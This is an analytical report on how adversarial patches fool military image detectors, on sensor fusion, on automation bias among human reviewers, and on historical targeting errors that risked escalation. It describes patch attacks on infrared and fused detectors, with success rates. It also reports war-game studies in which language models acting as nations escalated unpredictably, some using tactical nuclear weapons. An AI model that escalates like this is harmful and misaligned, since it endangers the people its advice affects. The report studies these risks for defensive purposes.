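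Newer designs try to get round this. *MEC-Patch* (2026) selects from a library of about 20 industrial materials with different emissivities, which can look different to a thermal camera even at the same temperature. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a surface whose emissivity can be adjusted electrically to suit the scene. The paper argues that existing infrared patches struggle outdoors because heat blurs their sharp edges and temperatures drift.

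Software that describes infrared images in words is also vulnerable, although the main test of this is weak. In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) added one computed pattern resembling swirls of warm air to overhead images. On average, this changed 48.5 per cent of the scene labels given by five image-recognition models. The pattern could alter a pixel by up to 100 of its 255 brightness levels, which is a large change, and simple stripes of the same strength changed 37.0 per cent of labels. These figures include changes to labels that were already wrong.

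The same pattern had little effect on whether six larger models recognised objects in the image, the ability closest to finding vehicles. One model's score for reporting heat cues rose from 87 to 94 per cent under attack, and Su and colleagues suggest that it mistook the false swirls for real heat. But stripes, hot blocks and sensor drift raised the score almost as much, so any disturbance seems to have this effect. It is also uncertain how many of the images were infrared. The team took them from general collections and removed those whose file names or metadata marked them as colour, which could leave unmarked colour pictures in the set.

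### When the sensors vote

RAND imagines an operation in which an army looks for a valuable target with a camera, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and equipment that detects radio signals. A sheet on a truck's roof fools the camera, but the truck still reflects radar pulses and its crew still talks on the radio. The simplest way to combine the three sensors is a majority vote, in which the system reports a target if at least two detect it.

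Suppose each sensor independently misses a truck one time in five, and a patch makes the camera miss it nine times in ten. The table shows the chance that the whole system misses the truck under a majority vote and under a rule that reports anything at least one sensor detects.

| Situation | Missed by majority vote | Missed when one sensor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | 10% | 1% |
| Patch on the roof | 33% | 4% |
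| Radio silence | 36% | 4% |
| Patch and radio silence | 92% | 18% |

Requiring two of the three sensors to agree works fairly well against the patch alone. But a truck can easily keep radio silence, which removes one of the three votes, so the system reports the truck only if the camera and the radar both detect it. Reporting a target when any one sensor detects it protects much better against hiding. However, if each sensor reported a target at one empty spot in a hundred, this rule would produce about 100 times as many false alarms as the vote. It would also help an enemy who sets out decoys, though a decoy that looks real to several sensors would pass the vote as well.

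Even when the truck's crew talks, the radio evidence can be fragile. RAND tested software that identifies speakers from their voices and found it was right 82 per cent of the time. Lowering the sampling rate of the recordings, by an amount too small for listeners to notice, cut its accuracy to 32 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently. Zhang and colleagues question this assumption, citing a road accident. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to RAND's account, which is based on the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. A person pushing a bicycle outside a crossing was unusual for more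 than one system at once, and a majority vote among them would have been wrong.

The case is good evidence that different sensors can fail together, but voting did not cause the crash. The investigators' timeline suggests that Uber's software relied on whichever sensor had reported most recently. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, it changed the woman's classification at least six times. Each change erased the record of her past positions, and whenever the software classed her as "other" it assumed that she was standing still. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and the safety board reported that this version would have avoided the collision.

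RAND's main recommendation is therefore that a fusion system keep a running list of objects and match each new detection to one of them, regardless of its label. If a truck carried an adversarial patch, the radar would put it on the list, and it would stay there even if the camera failed to detect a truck. Someone would still have to decide what to do when the sensors give conflicting results about an object.

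### One network, two images

Many newer systems replace voting with a single network that takes in both images and learns how much to rely on each. For visible light and infrared, RAND's 2022 claim that attacks were limited to one kind of sensor, and that several kinds together would probably defeat them, is out of date.

Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked three detectors that use both visible-light and infrared images. One co-author works at an academy of CASIC, a Chinese state missile manufacturer. On drone images of vehicles, a basic version of their patch, without a matching infrared pattern, hid 32 per cent of vehicles from the fusion model COMO. Adding the infrared pattern raised this to 53 per cent, and making the patch look like a natural surface lowered it to 44. In the same test, Long and colleagues' method hid 55 per cent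 and random patches hid 3.

The full attack hid 64 per cent, and COMO's average precision fell from 88 to 22 per cent. Most of the gain over the camouflaged patch came from moving the vehicle in the infrared image a short way from its position in the visible one. The network can match the heat to the shape only when the two positions line up.

A crew on the ground could not easily do this. The researchers cut the vehicle out of the infrared file, filled the hole and pasted the vehicle back a few pixels away. They meant the shift to represent the mismatch when two cameras record a moving vehicle at slightly different moments, which the attacker does not control. The figures of 44 to 53 per cent are a better guide to what a printed sheet might achieve, though these also come from edited images with a predicted infrared pattern.

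Misalignment also hurts detectors that combine optical images with SAR, even with no attacker involved. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that, in simulated conditions, an existing detector's average precision was 65.2 with cloud over the optical image, 68.7 when the radar image was shifted and its edges damaged, and 74.8 with extra speckle in the radar image. A new method that gives less weight to whichever image has become less useful raised these scores to between 77.6 and 80.6. It may help less against a patch, because a patch changes only how the truck looks, while cloud degrades the whole image.

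A fused network may also learn to depend mainly on one of its sensors. If that sensor is the camera, a patch could hide a truck that the radar still picks up. Developers can check for this by blanking out each sensor's image in turn and measuring how much the detector's performance drops. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of fused systems for cars under attacks on both the camera and the radar. But car radar is much cruder than SAR, so tests on cars are a poor guide to overhead systems.

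Nobody has demonstrated a physical attack on SAR, so nobody has tested a real object against a detector that combines SAR with a camera. An attacker would need a sheet to deceive the camera and reflectors to deceive the SAR, and the reflectors might reveal the place that the sheet was meant to hide. The defender has to observe the same spot with both sensors at about the same time, before the truck drives off. An army with few radar satellites has to choose which places to check with both, and if the camera has missed the truck, its images give the army no reason to choose that spot.

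## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers can reject a false detection, but they rarely see what the detector has missed. Most published patches are designed to cause such misses, including Adhikari and colleagues' patches for aircraft and Yan and colleagues' patches for clothing.

Psychologists similarly distinguish two kinds of error people make with automated aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, gives the usual definitions. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong alert. Almost all the experiments described below measure commission errors.

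### Ten launchers among ten thousand objects

Even the error that reviewers can see is hard to deal with when real targets are rare. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects of similar size and shape. Ten are missile launchers and the rest are lorries, sheds and other harmless things. The detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless objects, so it draws 9 correct boxes and about 100 wrong ones. The share of boxes that are correct is

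*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of objects that are launchers (0.001), *r* is the rate at which the detector finds them (0.9) and *f* is the rate at which it flags harmless objects (0.01). About 8 per cent of the boxes, or one in twelve, therefore contain a launcher. Finding every launcher would raise this only to 9 per cent, but making a tenth as many false flags would raise it to 47 per cent.

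Real targets are rare in satellite images. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the object an NGA analyst has to identify fills about 0.02 per cent of the picture. Police in Roseville, California, had a similar problem with license plate cameras. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), the cameras flagged 1,427 vehicles as stolen or used in a serious crime, and 71 per cent of the flags were wrong. Rarity is probably part of the reason, since very few of the cars that pass such a camera are stolen or have been used in a serious crime.

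If a cell of 20 had to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, one reviewer would need more than two hours to check the 109 boxes. At the 20 seconds that the Israeli intelligence source described, it would take 36 minutes. The next table assumes that a reviewer working alone judges 84 per cent of objects correctly, whether or not they are launchers. That figure comes from Bloomberg's comparison of soldiers with Maven and is only illustrative here. The rows differ in how often the reviewer defers to the software after disagreeing with it.

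| Reviewer gives way to the software | Launchers approved | Harmless objects approved | Harmless share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.6 | 16 | 68% |
| In a quarter of disagreements | 7.9 | 37 | 82% |
| In half of disagreements | 8.3 | 58 | 87% |
| Always | 9 | 100 | 92% |

A reviewer with independent judgement removes 84 of the 100 false targets, but two thirds of the targets on the approved list are still harmless. A second independent reviewer with the same accuracy would cut the remaining 16 false targets to about 3. That benefit disappears if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and defers to it.

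None of the rows includes the tenth launcher, which the detector missed. If the enemy fits patches that hide three quarters of the launchers the detector would have found, the reviewer receives 102 boxes instead of 109. Nobody would notice the drop, because the number of false boxes would vary by more than that from day to day.

### What the military has measured

The public figures are not enough to do this calculation for Maven. Bloomberg's 2024 comparison gives a single score of 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for soldiers, who were using several types of imagery according to the Kyiv Independent. If 60 per cent is the share of tanks that Maven found, the number of false boxes is unknown, and if it is the share of Maven's boxes that were correct, the number of missed tanks is unknown.

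The oldest figures are worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong.

The overconfident Air Force model of 2021, which was right about a quarter of the time, is also an old example, but the cause of its errors still matters. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the model did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It did worse when the data came from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, a change the article calls a subtle tweak.

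Defense One also explains why the problem is hard to fix with more training data. Developers of self-driving cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians from every angle, but few people can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles that way.

Officials' public statements since then have mostly been about speed. Asked about progress with AI in 2025, Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the agency ran its models, and that delays had fallen by 80 per cent. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts had gone through 40 per cent more imagery in a year. In one exercise, a targeting cell using Maven went from detection to engagement in minutes instead of hours, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that by May 2026 language models had raised the number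 of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, which works out to about one every 17 seconds.

NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* web page describes Maven's "high accuracy", but the passage on Maven gives no number. The agency probably has numbers, because it has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them part of Maven, according to MeriTalk. It has good reason to keep some of them secret, since an enemy who knew how Maven performed by weather, terrain and type of vehicle would know when and where to hide. An overall rate of false boxes would reveal much less, and it is the figure that would show how often reviewers need to reject a box. Maven is probably more accurate now than it was in 2024, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

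### Giving way to the machine

Several experiments have measured how often people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which the pictures hid some or all of the plane's features and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

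After answering, most people received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after a recommendation. That figure understates their deference, because people had no reason to change an answer that matched the recommendation. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so it must have contradicted people in about half. If they almost never switched when the advice agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements, as in the third row of the table.

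Knowledge of AI made a modest difference. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The predicted chance of people changing their answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot strike a balance.

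The switching rate alone cannot establish the last part, because people may also switch rarely out of stubbornness. The results for people with little confidence in their own ability are better evidence. When an algorithm offered them a correction, their accuracy rose with their knowledge of AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

The experiment gives less reason to single out machines than its title suggests. People followed the human analyst more often than the algorithm when the source was supposedly well tested, and preferred the algorithm only when both were still in testing.

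The study's main weakness is its participants' low skill. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so it was sensible for them to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because low-ranking personnel would do this kind of identification, but those personnel would have trained for it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task that people could do. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight grey pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and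 participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could be wrong.

Participants were right 72 per cent of the time before they got the robot's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they reversed their own in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. It would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, so they used some judgement about when to reverse. Participants who kept their answers had also started out more confident (66 on a 100-point scale) than those who reversed them (49).

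Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not try to model how the military identifies targets. Their participants relied on memory of a briefly shown image, while an analyst can keep looking at the picture. The task most resembles that of a reviewer who has seconds for each detection box.

### Does expertise help?

Experts who can study the image themselves also defer to the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

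| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Long experience more than doubled reviewers' chance of resisting the machine's wrong suggestions, but even experienced reviewers accepted them more than half the time. Fingerprint examiners have a similar weakness. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that when researchers shuffled the list of possible matches from a police database, examiners spent more time on whichever print the computer seemed to rank as most similar.

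*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* used a task closer to military work and found a milder result. People looked for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. They relied on the cues to a reasonable degree, even when tired. But the cues did not improve their performance when they were alert, and when they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. An operator who approves an incorrect detection late in a shift may therefore be more confident in it and less likely to seek a second opinion.

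Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a test in which students and other readers of X-rays gained 13.4 points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI helps overall if it is right in more than about 26 per cent of cases. Students gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, so their break-even point is about 42 per cent. A detector whose boxes are right one time in twelve would be well below both thresholds, though a reviewer looking for launchers would presumably learn to doubt the boxes after seeing so many false ones.

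### Reviewers who trust too little

The first users of Maven in Somalia learned to doubt it. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and it marked everything it could. Manson tells Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it. The team then sent someone familiar with watching drone video to sit with them and adjust how they used the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder.

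Analysts returned to the software, and during a live raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of them had seen. So a detector can also catch what its reviewers miss, and better design may have kept this one in use long enough to do so.

Years later, an army artillery targeter went from scepticism to clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the software had flagged each target, Manson told GZERO Media. Her account does not show how many of the accepted targets were wrong, and someone who has watched a tool improve may have good reason to accept more of its output. But such quick approval offers little protection when the software is wrong in an unfamiliar way, as the Air Force model was after its change of sensor.

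People with less at stake or less experience of the tool have also shown signs of distrust. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students in computer science tended to disagree with advice about cyber threats when it came from an AI. A pilot in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, switched off an AI assistant before it could help, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

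In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information, but also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. This may reconcile some of the conflicting results, since a reviewer can distrust a machine in general and still barely check its high-confidence cases.

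One simple change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with volunteers in Spain who judged defendants' guilt with help from a faulty AI. The AI's errors harmed their judgements more when they saw its answer first. The change reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because participants in the studies by Horowitz and Kahn and by Holbrook and colleagues also answered first and were still swayed by the machine. In the Maven Smart System, the yellow box is already on the picture when the analyst looks, so the analyst may never form a separate opinion.

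### Who looks at the pictures without boxes?

Pierson wants to make automated detection the default first step and have analysts justify any scanning by hand. She compares this to radiology, where the most effective systems make the first pass and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. Her argument from volume is strong, because people already leave most imagery unopened. She concedes that the military has little doctrine on how to use confidence scores. Her proposal has a drawback against patches, because scanning by hand is the only stage at which a person might find a vehicle that every model missed.

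Under Agarwal and colleagues' best policy, the software would decide the cases where it is confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. In a targeting system, a person would then review a truck whose patch had only partly worked. But a truck that scored 0.01, the average for printed roof patches against the public detector in the ARMOR tests, would count as a confident "nothing here", and no one would look. The policy also depends on confidence scores that reflect how accurate the model is, and the Air Force model's worst mistakes would not have been sent to a person.

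Even when an analyst opens the picture, a missing box may matter. An analyst who sees three trucks boxed at the edge of a wood may mistake the unmarked fourth for a shed, or stop searching after the third. The experiments above provide little evidence on this because their machines produced an assessment of every case. A direct test would give trained imagery analysts the same pictures without boxes, with every vehicle boxed, and with every vehicle boxed except one that carries a patch. If analysts found that vehicle less often in the third version than in the first, the boxes on the other vehicles would be helping to hide it. The test should also include vehicles without patches that the detector happens to miss, to separate the effect of the missing box from any effect the patch has on the human eye.

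## Can a misidentified target start or widen a conflict?

A wrong label that gets past its reviewers can end in a strike on the wrong people, and their government may strike back. Errors in reading overhead images could start a war, or draw more countries into one, in five main ways:

1. A detector marks something harmless as a target, the reviewers approve it, and a missile kills civilians or a third country's soldiers. Their government retaliates.
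2. One side hides a force from the other's detectors, moves it into place and attacks. The surprised side turns to weapons it had meant to hold back.
3. A detector reports tanks or aircraft massing where there are none. The government that gets the report mobilises, or attacks before the imagined blow lands.
4. An army learns that its detectors are unreliable or that an enemy has fooled them. It can no longer rule out an attack, so it prepares for one.
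5. A country that suffers a mistaken strike cannot inspect the attacker's software or orders. It takes the mistake for a decision and responds accordingly.

Most of these routes need nothing more than ordinary error.

| Route | Is ordinary error enough? | What a deliberate pattern or decoy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strike | Yes | The deceiver chooses the place and the victims |
| Hidden force | Rarely | Many vehicles disappear at once |
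| False mobilisation | Yes | The deceiver can fake a build-up at a chosen moment |
| Distrust of sensors | Yes | One discovered pattern casts doubt on earlier images |
| Error taken for intent | Yes | Even the attacker may be unable to explain the mistake |

Hiding a force is the exception because a detector's ordinary misses are scattered. If it misses one truck in five at random, it finds about 24 trucks in a column of 30. If every truck carries a pattern that makes the detector miss it nine times in ten, the detector finds about three, and misses the whole column only about 4 per cent of the time. But an analyst who sees three trucks may take them for routine traffic.

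### The case that deception is safer than force

Lemeire and colleagues, who designed the radar reflectors for a simulated tank, count "their lack of tendency to escalate into physical conflicts" among the attractions of adversarial attacks over missiles and directed-energy weapons, but offer no evidence for the claim. The comparison is fair for attacks that hide a target. An army that wants to stop a radar satellite from identifying its tanks could shoot at the satellite or put metal reflectors around the tanks on its own soil, and the reflectors hurt nobody. Armies have long used camouflage without their enemies treating it as an act of war. A false target is different because it works by making the deceived side act, and whoever sets it out cannot control what that side does.

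The sceptics have better support from history. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter searched the wars between states since 1816 for cases in which a country attacked because it feared an enemy was about to. He found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Leaders who fear an attack usually have political reasons to wait, such as not wanting to look like the aggressor.

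Leaders also respond less strongly when nobody has died. In the war games Erik Lin-Greenberg ran for *Wargame of Drones* (2022), security professionals retaliated less when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump called off the retaliatory strikes, said the 150 deaths he had been told to expect would be disproportionate, and suggested an Iranian officer had made a mistake. So a missile wasted on an empty decoy would probably not start a war, but a decoy that drew a missile onto occupied buildings might.

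### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings, which US Navy investigators later studied, showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The investigators thought an operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and that sailors under stress then interpreted the rest of the data to match. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, but the captain still fired.

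Iran did not retaliate openly but took its complaint to the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice. It had been at war with Iraq for almost eight years and was losing ground, and two weeks after the shooting it accepted a ceasefire resolution that it had resisted for a year. Iranian leaders said the Americans had acted deliberately. Some historians think this mistaken belief hastened the ceasefire, because it led Iran to think the United States was about to join the war fully on Iraq's side.

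Iran made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020, when a Revolutionary Guard air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after take-off, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and was expecting a counterattack. According to Iran's aviation authority, the crew had moved its launcher and not realigned it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees and the departing airliner appeared to be flying towards the capital. The crew tried to report the target, failed to get through, and fired without permission.

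Iran denied responsibility for three days before it admitted the error. The shootdown did not widen the conflict, partly because most of the dead were Iranian or Canadian and neither Canada nor Ukraine was a party to the fighting. Hours after the crash, Trump had also announced that Iran appeared to be standing down. A Canadian forensic team later found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, and the governments whose citizens died pursued Iran through legal channels.

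Software did not mislabel an image in either case. But both crews already expected an attack and had minutes or seconds to decide, and the crew near Tehran had also lost contact with its commanders. People cut off from reliable information assumed the worst, as expected under the fourth route. None of the victims' governments had both the means and the wish to hit back, so the outcomes are weak evidence of how an equal rival would respond.

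The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is closer to that situation. American aircraft killed three Chinese journalists because the CIA had picked the wrong building and the military's databases still listed the embassy at an old address, much like the outdated record behind the strike on the school at Minab. China rejected the explanation and suspended military contacts, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, but Beijing did not use force. Washington apologised and later paid compensation.

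### Errors that did widen a war

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were firing torpedoes at them. Within hours the commander on the scene, John Herrick, warned that "freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonarmen" might explain many of the reports. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam anyway, and on 7 August Congress passed the resolution that he used to expand the war. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that no attack happened that night and that intelligence officers had passed on only the intercepts that supported one.

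This is the clearest case of a false target widening a war, although the error was not the only cause. North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the destroyers two days earlier, and Johnson's staff had drafted a congressional resolution months before. The false contacts gave the government an occasion for an escalation it was already considering.

In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt sent its army into Sinai. Its chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, flew to Damascus to check, and saw aerial photographs that showed no build-up. President Nasser kept the troops where they were and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and on 5 June Israel attacked. The correct pictures arrived in time, but Nasser had already committed himself publicly, so better detectors would not have solved the problem.

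In the autumn of 1950, about 300,000 Chinese soldiers crossed into North Korea. They marched at night and hid from American reconnaissance aircraft by day, using discipline but no special technology. American intelligence greatly underestimated their number. General MacArthur launched an offensive in late November, and the Chinese counterattack drove his forces back down the peninsula. China had decided to fight in any case, so concealment affected the scale of the defeat more than the decision to go to war.

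### What war games add

In a war game that RAND staged for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), China confronted the United States and its allies in a near-future East Asia full of autonomous weapons. The players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. The speed of those weapons then led to unintended escalation. One game can show that such an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

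Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre write in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that when a machine fires, a rival cannot easily tell whether commanders ordered the shot, the machine malfunctioned or someone tampered with it. They propose an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules of conduct and a channel for discussing incidents. Such a channel would help after a misidentification only if the attacker had kept a record of what its software saw and was willing to show some of it to a rival.

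Newer studies have used language models as the players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let five models run simulated nations, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used later models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne also built in accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and these occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

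The models had only the information in their prompts, and no one would have died from a bad choice, so these results are a poor guide to what a president would do. The results are more relevant to the advice a president might get, now that language models work with Maven's detections.

None of these games directly tested a mislabelled image. Researchers could give several teams the same crisis with one false report of a missile launcher, and tell some teams that software had found it and others that an analyst had. A second set of teams could play the victims of the resulting strike, and only some would receive an admission of error and the image that caused it. Comparing how often the two groups of victims retaliated would measure how much the explanation affected retaliation.

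### Nuclear forces

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed an American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged this a false alarm and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Three weeks earlier, Soviet air defences had mistaken a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and a fighter had shot it down, killing 269 people, so both governments were already on edge.

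Petrov said years later that he had never been certain. A rough calculation shows why the missing radar confirmation mattered. If the chance of a real attack on any night were 1 in 100,000 and the satellites raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. If the radar also gave a false confirmation one time in 100, independently of the satellites, an alarm from both systems would still have at most about a 50% chance of being real.

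Whether Petrov prevented a war is disputed. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that no single officer could have started or stopped a nuclear launch, because the decision required confirmation from several sources. The incident still shows that one person who doubts a machine can stop an error early, a better outcome than most experiments on automation bias would predict. Petrov distrusted the sensor and had reason to think an attack was unlikely to take that form, so he assumed the alarm was false, whereas the crew near Tehran had been told to expect an attack and assumed they were facing one.

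Petrov's satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, so a printed pattern would not have fooled them. Image detectors affect nuclear stability in another way, by helping a country find its rival's mobile missile launchers. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), which drew on workshops with experts, describes the worry that a country might fire early if it thought its launchers were about to become easy to find. Some experts expected an enemy to trick any tracking system of this kind, with effects that could be good or bad. Patterns that kept launchers hidden could make both sides safer, since neither could be confident of destroying the other's missiles in a first strike. But a country that relied on patterns might panic if it learned that they had stopped working.

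Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress wrote into the annual defence act a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Russia joined none of these statements, and in late 2025 it and the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

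The word "informing" matters most for errors of identification, because Biden and Xi's agreement covers only the decision itself. A government could comply with it while software produced the warning, judged its reliability and drew up the options. The leader would then be like the analyst who sees only the boxes the software draws.

### MizarVision's pictures of American bases

Until recently only a few governments could find and label military equipment in satellite images across a whole region, but companies now sell this service. In the days before the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, MizarVision, a Chinese firm with fewer than 200 employees, posted labelled satellite images of American forces in the Middle East. The images showed aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 24 February and about 11 F-22 fighters at Ovda in Israel on 27 February, according to NDTV's *China's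 Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*.

Defense Intelligence Agency officials told ABC News in April that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using MizarVision's data to refine missile and drone strikes, according to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*. The agency has not published its evidence. Officials and intelligence experts were divided over whether America's adversaries used such tools, according to a Washington Post story from the same week, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). A person familiar with the platform said it had no real-time access to American imagery.

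John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, made the most specific argument in a letter to Pete Hegseth (2026). MizarVision had labelled seven E-3 radar aircraft and more than a dozen KC-135 tankers at Prince Sultan Air Base. On 27 March, Iranian missiles and drones hit the base, wounded at least twelve Americans, destroyed an E-3 and damaged at least five tankers.

The match between the labels and the damage is weak evidence. The aircraft were large, valuable and parked in the open, so any attacker would have wanted to hit them. The strike also came a month after the first pictures, although MizarVision kept posting new ones. Iran had other ways to see the base. Its Russian-built Khayyam satellite can resolve about 0.7 metres, according to The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*. An E-3 is about 66 pixels long at that resolution, so a person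 could have picked out the aircraft without AI while Iran could still receive the satellite's images.

The evidence against other Chinese firms is stronger than the evidence against MizarVision. On 8 May, the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced sanctions on three Chinese firms. It accused The Earth Eye of providing images to Iran and Chang Guang of photographing bases to support Iranian requests, but it listed only the publication of open-source images for MizarVision. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Enabling Iran* (2026), an official timeline, combines the three accusations, which makes MizarVision's role look better established than it is. The timeline also cites a Financial Times report, based on leaked Iranian documents, that the Revolutionary Guards had acquired a Chinese-made satellite and used it to watch American bases before and after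 drone strikes. China denied the report.

In August, the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that DadeNegar, an Iranian company, had used commercial Chinese satellite imagery for some of its work supporting Iranian targeting, but it did not mention MizarVision. The newsletter China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* calls the accusations against MizarVision and Chang Guang "quite vague" and suggests that Washington's real objection was that they shared pictures of the region after American companies had stopped. No public evidence links a MizarVision label to a particular missile.

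*China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) describes Chinese researchers' software for analyzing satellite images without human intervention. The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) covers a Chinese image-reading model trained on just 16 Nvidia chips. CNBC linked the model to a satellite that Iran reportedly used, but the records do not establish that Iran used the model.

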